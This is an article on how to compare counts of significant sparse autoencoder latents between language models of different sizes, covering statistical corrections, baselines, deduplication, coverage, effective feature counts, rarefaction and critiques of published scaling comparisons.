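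These studies used different thresholds and units, so their totals aren't strictly comparable. Still, height did not become genetically more complex between them. The 12,111 variants account for nearly all of the heritability that common variants can explain in Europeans, which suggests that the count for that group may be close to its limit. Researchers who count latents could look for a similar limit by repeating the test with 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 texts. If either model's count is still rising at 1,600, the comparison partly reflects the sample size.

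### Testing latents with knockoffs

Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg start from a separate test of each latent. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) instead uses model-X knockoffs, a method that tests many variables together. It generates an artificial copy of each latent, called a knockoff. The knockoffs reproduce the correlations among the real latents but are generated without using the labels, so a latent that carries information about the label should predict it better than its knockoff does.

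Enkhbayar applied this to Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled as positive or negative. The dictionary had 32,768 latents, of which he kept the 512 with the highest average activation. He then trained a single classifier on these latents and their 512 copies, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights towards zero. Each latent's score is the size of its own weight minus the size of its copy's weight:

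$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

A latent with no information about the label is as likely to score +0.2 as −0.2. The number of latents with a score of −*t* or less therefore estimates how many uninformative latents have a score of *t* or more. The method chooses the lowest threshold *t* that satisfies

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\max\left(1,\; \#\{j : W_j \ge t\}\right)} \le q$$

With *q* set to 0.1, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 latents passed. This implies that at most 11 of the 512 latents scored −0.158 or less.

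Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the latents carry information about sentiment and 75% do not. The method supports 25% as an estimate of the share it can detect, but it doesn't show that the other 75% carry no information, because a latent can fail the test for lack of power. He also interprets the most negative scores as signs of misleading latents, although uninformative latents should produce some negative scores by chance.

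The method has practical limits too. It needs more texts than latents, so Enkhbayar had to discard 98% of the dictionary before testing. The cut favours latents that are often active, yet the latent with the third-highest score fires on only 5% of the sentences. The guarantee also depends on an accurate model of how the latents vary together. Enkhbayar used a normal distribution, but real activations are never negative and are usually zero. The copies are random and he reports only one seed, so a second run could select a different number of latents.

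A knockoff count for one model is not comparable with a count from separate *t*-tests for another, because knockoffs test whether a latent adds information beyond the other latents. Two near-duplicates can both fail the knockoff test because each makes the other redundant, though both would pass separate *t*-tests.

### From association to causal effect

A difference that remains significant after any correction for multiple tests may still reflect a property other than the one being tested. In the reasoning study by Ma and colleagues, the 100 strongest latents had an average *d* between 0.68 and 1.04 in the main experiments. With 1,000 texts of each kind, a *d* of 0.68 gives a *z* of about 15, far beyond the Bonferroni threshold for millions of tests. But many of these latents also fired on text without reasoning once it contained a few characteristic tokens.

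Ma and colleagues placed single tokens at the start of such text, scattered them through it, and replaced other words with them. They also inserted two- and three-token phrases, and tokens together with their usual context. A latent counted as context-dependent if none of these insertions produced a statistically significant rise in its activation with a *d* of at least 0.2. The table shows how many of the 100 strongest latents were context-dependent in two sizes of Gemma 3. One set of reasoning texts covered mathematics and the other general questions.

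| Layer | Mathematics, 4B | Mathematics, 12B | General, 4B | General, 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 10 | 21 | 21 | 17 |
| 22 | 10 | 55 | 22 | 44 |
| 27 | 11 | 25 | 28 | 36 |

The larger model has more context-dependent latents in five of the six comparisons, which could suggest that it represents reasoning more abstractly. But the layers are matched only by absolute depth, so layer 22 is about two-thirds of the way through the 4B model and less than halfway through the 12B model. Low power would also inflate these counts, because a latent counts as context-dependent when the test finds no effect.

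The apparent advantage disappeared in the next stage of the study. Ma and colleagues tested 248 of the context-dependent latents from these two models and a version of Llama 8B trained for reasoning. For each latent, a language model generated a hypothesis about the pattern it detected, then wrote two kinds of counterexample. One kind was text without reasoning that activated the latent to at least half its previous maximum. The other was a paraphrase of real reasoning that kept the meaning but reduced the activation to less than 5% of that maximum. The process stopped after ten rounds or once there were three counterexamples of each kind, whichever came first.

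None of the 248 latents qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, and the language model classified 236 of them as confounds with high confidence. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given". Ma and colleagues offer a possible explanation based on a simplified mathematical model. Reasoning can take many forms but a stock phrase varies little, so representing the phrase incurs a smaller penalty on activity.

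The test covers only single latents selected for their association with reasoning text. The result doesn't show that the models lack representations of reasoning, because they could represent it through combinations of many latents.

A latent can also track the right property without affecting the model's answer. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a simple mathematical example in which two latents always have the same activation and the model uses only the second. The first predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone has no effect. A larger sample doesn't help, because the two latents never differ on natural text.

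To estimate the effect of changing a latent, Guo and colleagues used the model's gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each activation. If *H* is the activation, Δ(*H*) the change made by the intervention, and *F* the log-probability of the answer, the estimated effect is

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\Delta(H) \cdot \nabla F(H)\,\right]$$

They selected latents by their association with the output on factual, language and arithmetic tasks, applying the Benjamini–Hochberg correction within each task. In one example, the prompt for Gemma-2-9B was "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Zeroing the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while zeroing the 23rd-ranked latent raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

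The number of selected latents, counted separately for each task, was 46 in GPT-2, 230 in Gemma-2-2B, 457 in Gemma-2-9B and 23 in Llama-3.1-8B. But in all four models, the estimated effect of changing a latent was typically only 3% to 5% of what its association with the output implied. We can therefore infer little about how strongly latents influence the answer from the 20-fold difference in counts between Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, which are similar in size.

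Guo and colleagues also set latents to zero one at a time and measured the effect. Among the latents that had any effect, the gradient predicted its direction correctly 91% to 97% of the time, compared with 17% to 35% for the association. The association scored below 50% partly because it was measured only at the last token, so it predicted no change for latents that fire only earlier, and those predictions counted as wrong. The gradient became unreliable when the researchers pushed latents to five times their maximum observed activation.

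Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, tested whether latents that predict wrong answers help to cause them. They used eight multiple-choice datasets and eight dictionaries for Gemma 3 1B and 4B. Of the 81,304 latents they ranked, 2,205 passed filters that removed those with weak or inconsistent evidence and those linked to artefacts such as the answer letter or the prompt format. They narrowed these to 55, which they weakened, strengthened or set to their average activation while the model read the question or the answer options.

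These interventions corrected 0.189% of wrong answers, compared with 0.058% for randomly chosen active latents. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.024 to 0.257 percentage points, so the selected latents seem to have more influence. But intervening on them changed 35 wrong answers to right and 36 right answers to wrong. The direction of a latent's effect was also unstable when Nourbakhsh and colleagues changed the prompt format or the order of the answers. When they intervened on the last token of the prompt instead, the selected latents shifted the model's preference between answers less than random ones did.

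## How can counts be put on a common scale?

Researchers can compare counts from different dictionaries by dividing each count by the number of latents or layers, subtracting the number expected by chance, merging duplicates, or replacing the count with another measure. Each adjustment corrects for something different, so which model ranks higher can depend on the adjustment used.

In an invented example, model A has 26 layers and model B has 42. Both have 16,384 latents per layer, like the narrowest complete sets for Gemma 2 2B and 9B. A researcher tests both models on the same 400 texts, 200 of each kind. At a threshold of *p* < 0.0001, 1,200 of A's 425,984 latents and 1,900 of B's 688,128 latents pass.

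| Measure | A | B | Higher | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw count | 1,200 | 1,900 | B | B's dictionaries contain more latents that pass |
| Share of all latents | 0.282% | 0.276% | A | A random latent is about equally likely to pass in either model |
| Share of live latents | 0.313% | 0.394% | B | A random live latent is more likely to pass in B |
| Average per layer | 46.2 | 45.2 | A | An average layer has about as many in either model |
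| Excess over shuffled labels | 1,162 | 1,852 | B | Chance passes don't explain B's higher raw count |
| Latents with *d* of at least 0.5 | 610 | 540 | A | A has more latents with a medium or large effect |
| Distinct concepts after merging | 840 | 760 | A | B's significant latents contain more near-duplicates |
| Concepts covered on a list of 200 | 142 | 151 | B | B has a latent for slightly more of these concepts |

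The statements in the last column are all compatible, although the lead changes six times.

### Dividing by latents or layers

With *N* significant latents in a set *L* of layers, the simplest adjustments are

$$\frac{N}{\sum_{\ell \in L} M_\ell} \;\text{(all latents)}, \qquad \frac{N}{\sum_{\ell \in L} M_\ell^{\mathrm{live}}} \;\text{(live latents)}, \qquad \frac{N}{|L|} \;\text{(per layer)}$$

Dividing by the total number of latents removes the advantage of having more latents to test. A is then ahead by 2%, but this gap is too small to mean anything. Chance would typically change the ratio of two counts this size by about 4%, even if latents passed independently.

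Dividing by dictionary size is also valid only if the number of significant latents grows in proportion to the dictionary, which is unlikely if many of the extra latents are dead or represent rarer things. Suppose a wider set of dictionaries for B, with 131,072 latents per layer, has 6,000 significant latents. The raw count has more than tripled, but the share of latents that are significant has fallen from 0.276% to 0.109%.

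The average count per layer adds no new evidence here. Every layer has 16,384 latents, so the average is the share of all latents multiplied by 16,384. The two measures can give different comparisons only when dictionary size varies between layers or models.

Dividing by live latents leaves out those that could never pass. If 90% of latents are live in A and 70% in B, the totals are about 383,000 and 482,000, and B leads again. But the result depends on the definition of "live". Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of 2,048 latents on a one-layer language model. Over a million tokens, 99.3% of the latents fired at least once, but 75.4% fired at less than a tenth of the average rate. If 50 frequently active latents were significant, they would make up 2.5% of live latents if "live" means firing at least once, and 9.9% if it means firing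 at a tenth of the average rate or more.

Training also affects how many latents are in regular use. When Baker and Li added a penalty on squared activations, almost no latents activated at less than a tenth of the average rate, but the dictionary explained 84.6% of the variance in the model's activations instead of 90.0%.

Some definitions of a live latent don't involve firing. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) calls a latent alive if the cosine similarity between its encoder and decoder directions is above 0.1. A latent could meet this definition and never fire on the researcher's texts. Shares of live latents from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same definition.

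Researchers can also cut the larger dictionary to the same number of live latents as the smaller one. Baker and Li did this with two types of SAE trained on Pythia-70M. One had only 1,474 live latents, so they kept only the 1,474 most frequently used latents in the other. They then compared the SAEs on two benchmarks that measure the effect of removing selected latents. The SAE that started with 1,474 live latents scored 0.102 against the trimmed SAE's 0.020 on one benchmark, and 0.106 against 0.191 on the other. Equalising the dictionaries did not settle which SAE was better, and Baker and Li cite a later audit that recommends avoiding both benchmarks.

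### Subtracting a count from shuffled labels

A shuffled-label baseline estimates how many latents would pass if the labels had nothing to do with the texts. The researcher randomly reassigns the labels, keeping the number of texts in each group, and repeats the whole analysis. After *R* shuffles, with *N*<sub>r</sub> latents passing in shuffle *r*, the excess is

$$N_{\mathrm{excess}} = N - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} N_r$$

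If the *p*-values are accurate, about one live latent in 10,000 passes the threshold used here by chance. That gives 38 in A and 48 in B, so the excess is 1,162 in A and 1,852 in B. Real activations aren't normally distributed, so the shuffled counts may be much higher than 38 and 48, and subtracting them to get the excess corrects for that.

The average alone can hide a lot of variation. If 500 latents fire together, a shuffle that happens to separate the texts on which they fire could make all 500 pass. Researchers should therefore also report how often a shuffled count reaches the real one:

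$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{r : N_r \ge N\}}{R + 1}$$

*Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) uses this formula with 1,000 shuffles, but for a classifier's performance instead of a count. Its texts are grouped by scenario, and the study relabels each group as a unit. Where the original analysis used the data to choose a setting, the study makes that choice again for every shuffle.

Relabelling related texts as a group matters. Suppose the 200 texts of each kind cover 10 topics, with 20 texts per topic. Many latents that respond to a single topic could pass the test. Shuffling the labels of individual texts would split each topic between the two labels, so few of these latents would pass and the baseline would be too low. Relabelling whole topics would keep each topic's texts together, so these latents could still pass and be counted in the baseline.

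Shuffling the labels can also change the structure of the data. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which studies the effect of cues on a model's answers to multiple-choice questions, shuffled the answer options separately for each training item. The pairs of options formed between one and three separate networks in the real data, but always formed a single network in the shuffled data.

The comparison with shuffled data also depends on the statistic used. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) compared the largest difference in mean activation for any latent with the largest difference under each of 200 shuffles. The real value was 31.55, while the shuffled values averaged 1.43 and never reached it. But dividing each difference by the latent's standard deviation made the shuffled values look larger than the real ones, which the paper attributes to noise in the standard deviations.

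Subtracting the baseline removes false positives but not confounds. In the GPT-2 study, for example, shuffling would break the link between task failure and the word "keys", so the latent for that word would still be part of the excess. Subtraction also doesn't correct for feature splitting or differences in dictionary size.

### Counting at a fixed effect size

Another option is to count latents whose effect size reaches a fixed minimum, using the same number of texts for both models:

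$$N_d = \sum_{\ell \in L} \sum_{i=1}^{M_\ell} \mathbf{1}\left[\, |d_{\ell,i}| \ge 0.5 \,\right]$$

Unlike a significance test, this criterion doesn't count weaker and weaker effects as the sample grows. But it still needs a large enough sample, because estimates of *d* vary by chance. With 200 texts of each kind, less than one live latent with no real effect would reach 0.5 in either model, on average. With 50 texts of each kind, about 4,800 such latents would reach it in A and 6,000 in B.

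The minimum effect size also excludes some very specific latents. A latent that fires at a fixed strength on 5% of texts about a subject, and never on other texts, has a *d* of only 0.32. A dictionary that splits features finely will contain more latents like this, so it can have more significant latents but fewer with a *d* above 0.5. This would explain why B has the higher raw count while A has more latents above the minimum effect size.

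### Merging near-duplicates

Researchers can merge latents with similar directions and count what remains. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) did this in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* for latents from SAEs trained with different seeds, using a greedy procedure that keeps a latent only if its similarity to those already kept is below 0.7.

The order can change the total. Suppose three directions lie in a plane, 37 degrees apart. Each neighbouring pair has a similarity of 0.8, but the outer two have only 0.28. Starting with the middle direction removes both of the others and leaves one latent. Starting with an outer direction removes only the middle one and leaves two.

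In the invented example, merging duplicates removes 30% of A's significant latents and 60% of B's, leaving 840 in A and 760 in B. B could have more duplicates because its features persist through more layers or because its dictionaries split features more finely. However, a stricter definition of a duplicate might remove only 10% of A's latents and 20% of B's, leaving 1,080 in A and 1,520 in B.

The count can depend heavily on the definition. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) estimates how many distinct units of text language models could produce for several tasks, and groups the units by shared words at two levels of detail. With the coarser grouping, the estimates level off at about 191 units for one task and 550 for another. Grouping by shared words separates paraphrases that have few words in common, which inflates the estimated share of new units. Two latents for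 the same concept could also be counted separately if their directions differ.

Two training runs can represent the same information with different sets of latents. Gerasimov and colleagues found that this is common among latents that rarely recur between runs. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the seed. These unstable latents had different directions in each run, but together they spanned much the same part of the activation space. Comparing directions one pair at a time therefore won't merge them.

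One alternative is to weight each significant latent by its reappearance probability, the share of other runs that contain a latent with a similarity of at least 0.7. This probability averaged about 0.75 in GPT-2. The sum of these probabilities estimates how many of the significant latents would have a counterpart in another run. If the average were 0.8 for A's significant latents and 0.5 for B's, the totals would be nearly equal, at 960 and 950.

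This weighting gives less influence to latents that seem to matter less. Stable latents fired on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%. Gerasimov and colleagues compensated for this difference by removing four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, but removing the unstable ones still had a much smaller effect on reconstruction and text prediction. However, estimating the probabilities requires many dictionaries per model, and a low probability may reflect the dictionary's width. In one embedding model, Peng and colleagues found that 91.8% of latents matched between two runs at a width of 512, compared with 54.5% at 32,768, though the wider dictionaries also used twice as many active latents.

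Pooling several runs before merging can introduce a similar bias. At these match rates, combining two runs would give about 8% more distinct latents than one run at the smaller width and 46% more at the larger width. The wider dictionary would appear to gain many more concepts, even though both pairs of runs came from the same model.

### Checking a fixed list of concepts

Feature splitting has less influence if the researcher writes a list of concepts in advance and checks how many have a matching latent. With *K* concepts, the coverage is

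$$C = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}\left[\, \max_i \, a_{ik} \ge \tau \,\right]$$

where *a*<sub>ik</sub> measures how well latent *i* identifies concept *k*, and τ is the pass mark. Ten latents for weekdays count once, and both models have the same maximum score. Studies of protein models use known biological annotations in this way. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses fish anatomy to test whether latents from an image model match parts such as the head and dorsal fin, without giving the SAE any labels for those parts.

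The pass mark has to allow for the number of latents searched. With 200 texts of each kind, the best of several hundred thousand latents would reach a *d* of about 0.46 by chance, so a pass mark of 0.4 would give both invented models nearly full coverage even if the labels were random. As with picking a model's best layer, the remedy is to choose latents on half of the texts and score them on the other half.

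We can compare the models concept by concept because we test both against the same list. Suppose 130 of the 200 concepts have a latent in both models, 12 only in A and 21 only in B. If neither model had an advantage, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 21 would occur about 16% of the time. B's lead is therefore weak evidence of better coverage, even for this list.

Coverage also depends on which concepts are on the list. A large model might represent many distinctions that the researcher didn't think to include. If both models cover nearly every concept, the list is too easy to show a difference. Coverage can also miss a concept that one dictionary splits into several latents, if none of them is good enough to pass on its own.

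### The effective number of features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, propose a measure that doesn't classify latents as significant or not. They run a sample of text or other data through the model and add up each latent's activations. If latent *i* has activation *z*<sub>is</sub> on example *s*, its share of the total is

$$r_i = \frac{\sum_s |z_{is}|}{\sum_j \sum_s |z_{js}|}$$

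They then calculate the entropy of these shares, which measures how evenly the latents divide the total, and take its exponential:

$$H = -\sum_i r_i \ln r_i, \qquad F = e^{H}$$

*F*, the effective number of features, is the number of equally active latents that would have the same entropy. Bereska and colleagues interpret it as the smallest number of neurons that could represent the features without interference. Their measure of superposition is *F* divided by the layer's actual number of neurons. A value above 1 means that the features have to share neurons.

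Suppose four latents have 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 12.5% of the total activation. The entropy is 0.5 ln 2 + 0.25 ln 4 + 2 × 0.125 ln 8 ≈ 1.213, so *F* is about 3.36. The table compares this with other cases, assuming a layer of two neurons.

| Shares of total activation | Effective number, *F* | Ratio to neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 50%, 25%, 12.5%, 12.5% | 3.36 | 1.68 |
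| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 1.18 | 0.59 |
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 12.5%, 12.5% | 4.76 | 2.38 |

Dead latents add nothing to *F*, and rare or weak ones add little. But the measure doesn't correct for feature splitting. The last row is the same as the second, except that the largest latent has split into two equal halves, which raises *F* from 3.36 to 4.76.

To validate the measure, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy models that compress 20 known features into 5 neurons, varying how often each feature is present. They measured superposition directly from the models' weights, then trained SAEs with 40 latents and calculated the same measure from the latents' activations. The two sets of results had a correlation of 0.94. An older measure based on the size of the weights gave values of 0.1 to 0.7 when applied to the SAEs, but the correct values were between 1 and 4.

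A correlation of 0.94 means that the measure ranks these toy models well, but an *F* of 500 doesn't necessarily correspond to 500 features. Bereska and colleagues recommend using the measure only for comparisons. The correlation was lower when the sparsity penalty was extreme, when the dictionary was too small for the features, or when it was so large that features split.

One experiment tested the effect of dictionary size on a task with three subtasks. Each input contained 12 binary digits, four per subtask, and a code that selected one subtask. The network had to determine whether that subtask's four digits contained an odd number of ones. It had 64 hidden neurons, and the dictionaries ranged from 32 to 1,024 latents.

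With a penalty λ of 0.1 or more, the effective number levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a λ of 0.01, it was still rising at the largest dictionary size, which Bereska and colleagues attribute to feature splitting. A λ of 10 suppressed the features entirely. Researchers could run the same check on a language model, but a plateau would show only that the result is stable at that penalty, not that the latents match the model's own features.

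The study's only language model was Pythia-70M. In the layer 1 MLP (the part of the layer that processes each token separately), about 21,000 of 32,768 latents were active. The main text gives 5,600 effective features, while a figure caption gives 10,000, or about 20 per neuron. The estimates levelled off after about 20,000 samples, so the amount of text probably doesn't explain the discrepancy.

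*F* also describes everything a layer represents rather than a single subject. A researcher could calculate the shares among significant latents only, but the result would still depend on the significance test. Because the shares use the strength of activations, a latent that fires at 3,000 on one token in 1,000 counts as much as one that fires at 3 on every token. The massive activations in many language models could therefore strongly affect *F*.

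### Can models of different widths have identical settings?

Bereska and colleagues acknowledge that the effective number depends on the dictionary, but argue that relative differences remain meaningful when researchers analyse networks "under identical configurations". This is reasonable for two networks with the same architecture, such as one trained with dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training) and one trained without it. But when the networks have different widths, keeping one setting the same changes another.

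The effective number *F* can't exceed the number of latents in the dictionary. In experiments on adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to mislead it, Bereska and colleagues gave each dictionary four times as many latents as the layer had neurons. The hidden layers of the simplest networks they compared had between 8 and 512 neurons, so the maximum *F* ranged from 32 to 2,048, while the maximum ratio of *F* to neurons stayed at 4.

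With equal dictionary sizes, the maximum number of features per dimension differs instead. A dictionary of 16,384 latents allows up to 21.3 features per dimension in GPT-2 small, but only 7.1 in Gemma 2 2B, whose residual stream is three times as wide. These limits matter most when *F* is close to the dictionary size, but other effects of dictionary size, such as feature splitting and merging, occur even when *F* is well below it.

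The same penalty can also have different effects when activations differ in scale. If a model's activations are *c* times as large, the squared reconstruction error is *c*² times as large but the activity penalty is only *c* times as large. Training with penalty λ is then equivalent to training on the original activations with a penalty of λ/*c*. With activations ten times as large, a λ of 0.1 acts like a λ of 0.01. In the test above, one of these two values produced a plateau and the other produced continued growth.

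Rescaling both models' activations to the same average size would fix this mismatch, but not the difference in width. The same λ could still produce different numbers of active latents or different reconstruction quality.

Bereska and colleagues avoid part of the problem by comparing proportional changes. For each network, they measured how the effective number of features changed as adversarial training became stronger, then divided by that network's value without such training. A network that went from 20 to 30 features and one that went from 1,000 to 1,500 would both show a 50% increase. Researchers could use the same approach to test whether fine-tuning increases a count by a larger percentage in a larger language model than in a smaller one, but they couldn't use it to tell which model started with more features.

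### Rarefaction

Ecologists have a similar problem when they compare the number of species at two sites. A larger sample usually contains more species, even if the sites are equally diverse. Rarefaction estimates how many species each site would have shown in a smaller sample of equal size. If a sample contains *T* animals from *K* species, with *T*<sub>i</sub> animals of species *i*, the expected number of species among *n* animals drawn at random is

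$$S(n) = K - \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{\binom{T - T_i}{n}}{\binom{T}{n}}$$

Each term in the sum is the probability that a species is missing from the smaller sample. Suppose one site yields 10 animals from four species, with counts of 5, 3, 1 and 1, and another yields 4 animals from three species. A random draw of 4 animals from the first site would contain 2.6 species on average, which is fewer than the three found at the second site, even though the first site has the higher raw count.

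Nobody appears to have applied rarefaction to SAE latents. The nearest use is in *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), which compares the diversity of claims that language models make about a topic. It groups claims with the same meaning and treats each group as a species. Before comparing models, it reduces their sets of claims to equal coverage, the probability that a new claim would belong to a group already seen.

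Ecologists often prefer to compare samples at equal coverage rather than equal size. *Diversity–Elevation Relationships of Vascular Plants in Austral Temperate Ecosystems Are Strata Dependent* explains that the same sample size can be enough to describe a site with few species but too small for a more diverse one. A common estimate of coverage is one minus the share of individuals whose species appears only once in the sample.

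A sample can have high coverage and still miss many rare species. *A shortcut to sample coverage standardization in metabarcoding data provides new insights* gives the example of a community in which three species make up 95% of the animals and 100 others make up the rest. A sample containing only the three common species has a coverage of 95% but misses 97% of the species.

How well rarefaction works for latents depends on what counts as an animal. If each firing of a latent is an animal and each latent is a species, rarefaction estimates how many latents would be live in a smaller sample of text. This would help researchers compare counts of live latents between studies that used different amounts of text. They should draw whole texts rather than single firings, because the tokens in a text are related.

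Equalising coverage would achieve little here. A sample of a million tokens with 44 active latents per token contains 44 million firings. Even if 10,000 latents fired only once, the estimated coverage would be 99.98%.

Drawing latents at random from the larger dictionary is no more useful than comparing the shares of all latents that are significant. If we drew 425,984 of B's 688,128 latents, as many as A has, about 1,176 would be significant on average, compared with A's 1,200. The shares differ by the same 2%.

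Rarefaction is more useful if each significant latent is treated as an animal and each merged concept as a species. Suppose 380 of B's 760 concepts have one latent each and the other 380 have four. A random draw of 1,200 of B's 1,900 significant latents would include about 613 concepts, compared with A's 840. With the number of significant latents equal, A's lead grows from 80 concepts to about 227. The result still depends on the merging rule, and a random subset of latents isn't equivalent to a smaller trained dictionary, which could have covered some of the missing concepts with broader latents.

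Baker and Li's experiment suggests that trimming a dictionary can sometimes approximate training a smaller one. They trained a new SAE with 1,474 latents and compared it with the larger SAE cut to its 1,474 most used latents. The scores were almost the same on one benchmark and slightly different on the other (0.203 and 0.191). But the first benchmark's scores differed by 0.075 on average across several datasets. The tests also didn't measure how many concepts each dictionary covered.

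Ecologists also extrapolate their curves to larger samples. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* recommends extending species counts to no more than two or three times the smallest sample. In *Monitoring recovery of tree diversity during tropical forest restoration*, the curves were still rising at twice the observed sample size, so the estimated totals were only lower bounds. Measures that give less weight to rare species, such as the exponential of entropy, are less sensitive to sample size. Bereska and colleagues' effective number uses the same formula.

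Extrapolation would estimate how many latents in an existing dictionary would eventually fire, and that number can't exceed the dictionary's size. Unlike species, which exist whether or not anyone surveys them, latents exist only because a researcher trained a dictionary of a certain width. Running more text through that dictionary can't reveal features for which it has no latent.

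## What do published comparisons between small and large models show?

Four recent studies count the latents or neurons that pass some test in models of different sizes. The study that found the largest increase also changed the most settings between models. The clearest evidence comes from protein models with dictionaries of equal size.

### Interpretable features in Qwen and Llama

The largest increase is in *ScopeSAE*, which reports 32 times as many interpretable features in Llama-3.1-8B as in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Llama-3.1-8B has 16 times as many parameters. The paper concludes that "larger models genuinely contain more decomposable factors".

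The method trains one SAE on activations from several layers. For each token, it estimates how much each layer's activation *h*<sub>ℓ</sub> contributes to the prediction of the next token:

$$s_\ell = h_\ell \cdot \nabla_{h_\ell} \log p(\text{next token})$$

The SAE then receives only the activation from the layer with the highest score. The candidate layers run from about a quarter to three quarters of the way through the model.

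A latent counts as interpretable if, in a sample of 10 million tokens, its activation exceeds 15 and it is active in at least four contexts. This rule measures how strongly and how often a latent fires, not whether it has a clear meaning. As a separate check on meaning, GPT-4o rated 100 random latents from the Llama-3.2-1B dictionary, and they averaged 4.44 out of 5.

The table shows how the settings changed along with the counts.

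| | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary size | 7,168 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
| Active latents per token | 32 | 64 | 128 |
| Candidate layers | 13 | 9 | 17 |
| Interpretable features | 433 | 5,319 | 14,022 |
| Share of dictionary | 6.0% | 32.5% | 42.8% |

The 32-fold increase is sevenfold when measured as a share of the dictionary. Most of the increase occurs between the Qwen model and the smaller Llama model, where the count rises 12-fold. Between the two Llama models, the count rises by a factor of 2.6, but the dictionary size and the number of active latents both double, so the share of interpretable latents grows by only about a third.

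The jump may not be due mainly to the change of model family. The paper also tested a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and says the feature count rises with each increase in model size across all four models. If so, the larger Qwen model has more than 5,319 interpretable features, at least 12 times as many as the smaller one.

A more likely problem is the threshold of 15. Before encoding an activation, the method subtracts the mean of its values and divides by their standard deviation. This gives every activation a length of √*d*, where *d* is its number of dimensions, which is about 30 in the 0.5B model, 45 in the 1B model and 64 in the 8B model. Each latent's direction has length 1, so a latent active at 15 contributes a vector half as long as the whole activation in the smallest model, but less than a quarter as long in the largest. If the latents' directions are perpendicular, at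 most 3 of them can exceed 15 on the same token in the smallest model, compared with 18 in the largest.

If the threshold was 15 in every model, it was stricter for the smaller models relative to the length of their activations. A threshold of half the activation's length would be about 15, 23 and 32 in the three models. The effect of this change on the counts is hard to predict, because the larger models also divide each activation among more latents, so an average active latent may be about equally strong in all three. Recounting with the scaled thresholds would show how much the counts change.

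In the paper's tests on Llama-3.2-1B, the feature count depended much more on the type of SAE than on the random seed or training text. Counts from three seeds had a standard deviation of 46 features, and changing the text or using three times as much gave counts between 5,300 and 5,654. With the same dictionary size and counting rule, a standard TopK SAE at one layer had 2,916 interpretable features, a little over half as many as *ScopeSAE*.

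The researchers also trained a separate TopK SAE at every layer of the 1B model, each with between 2,675 and 3,135 interpretable features. The SAEs at the nine layers that *ScopeSAE* uses have 27,046 in total, almost twice *ScopeSAE*'s count of 14,022 for the 8B model. Depending on the method, the 1B model could therefore have a fifth as many features as the 8B model or nearly twice as many.

These results support only the conclusion that the dictionary contains a larger number of strongly active latents when dictionary size and the number of active latents grow with the model. Larger models may still represent more, but the counts can't show this because too many settings changed together.

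### Concepts in protein models

*Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (Parsan, Yang and Yang, 2025) compares two models from the ESM2 family, which treat a protein as a text whose tokens are amino acids. The smaller model has 8 million parameters (8M) and the larger has 3 billion (3B). The main SAE settings were the same for both models, and each dictionary had 20,480 latents, with 100 active per token.

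They compared the latents with 476 biological concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database in which experts have labelled parts of proteins. To score how well a latent matches a concept, they used

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The precision *P* is the share of the latent's activations that fall inside a labelled region. The recall *R* is the share of labelled regions in which the latent fires. Suppose a sample contains 5 zinc fingers (small structures held together by a zinc ion). A latent fires on 10 amino acids, 8 of them in zinc fingers, and it fires in 3 of the 5 zinc fingers. Its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 score is 0.69. A concept counted as covered if at least one latent had an F1 score above 0.5.

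Parsan and colleagues also counted the pairs of a latent and a concept that scored above 0.5. They did all of this with two types of SAE, TopK and Matryoshka. A Matryoshka SAE divides its latents into nested groups and trains each group to reconstruct the activation on its own. The smallest group has to represent broad properties, and the latents added in larger groups represent the details.

| | 8M | 3B | Ratio |
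|---|---|---|---|
| **Matryoshka** | | | |
| Concepts covered | 72 | 233 | 3.2 |
| Pairs | 287 | 2,677 | 9.3 |
| Pairs per covered concept | 4.0 | 11.5 | 2.9 |
| **TopK** | | | |
| Concepts covered | 95 | 233 | 2.5 |
| Pairs | 844 | 2,461 | 2.9 |
| Pairs per covered concept | 8.9 | 10.6 | 1.2 |

With TopK SAEs, the larger model covers 2.5 times as many concepts as the smaller one and has 2.9 times as many pairs. With Matryoshka SAEs, it covers 3.2 times as many concepts and has 9.3 times as many pairs. The choice of SAE therefore affects the ratio of pairs much more than the ratio of concepts.

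The last row for each SAE type explains the difference. The number of pairs equals the number of covered concepts multiplied by the average number of latents that match each one. In the 8M model, the TopK SAE has more than twice as many matching latents per concept as the Matryoshka SAE, perhaps because it splits concepts more finely. In the 3B model, the two types are nearly equal. A researcher who used only Matryoshka SAEs could have reported a ninefold increase in biological features, but most of that increase would disappear with TopK SAEs.

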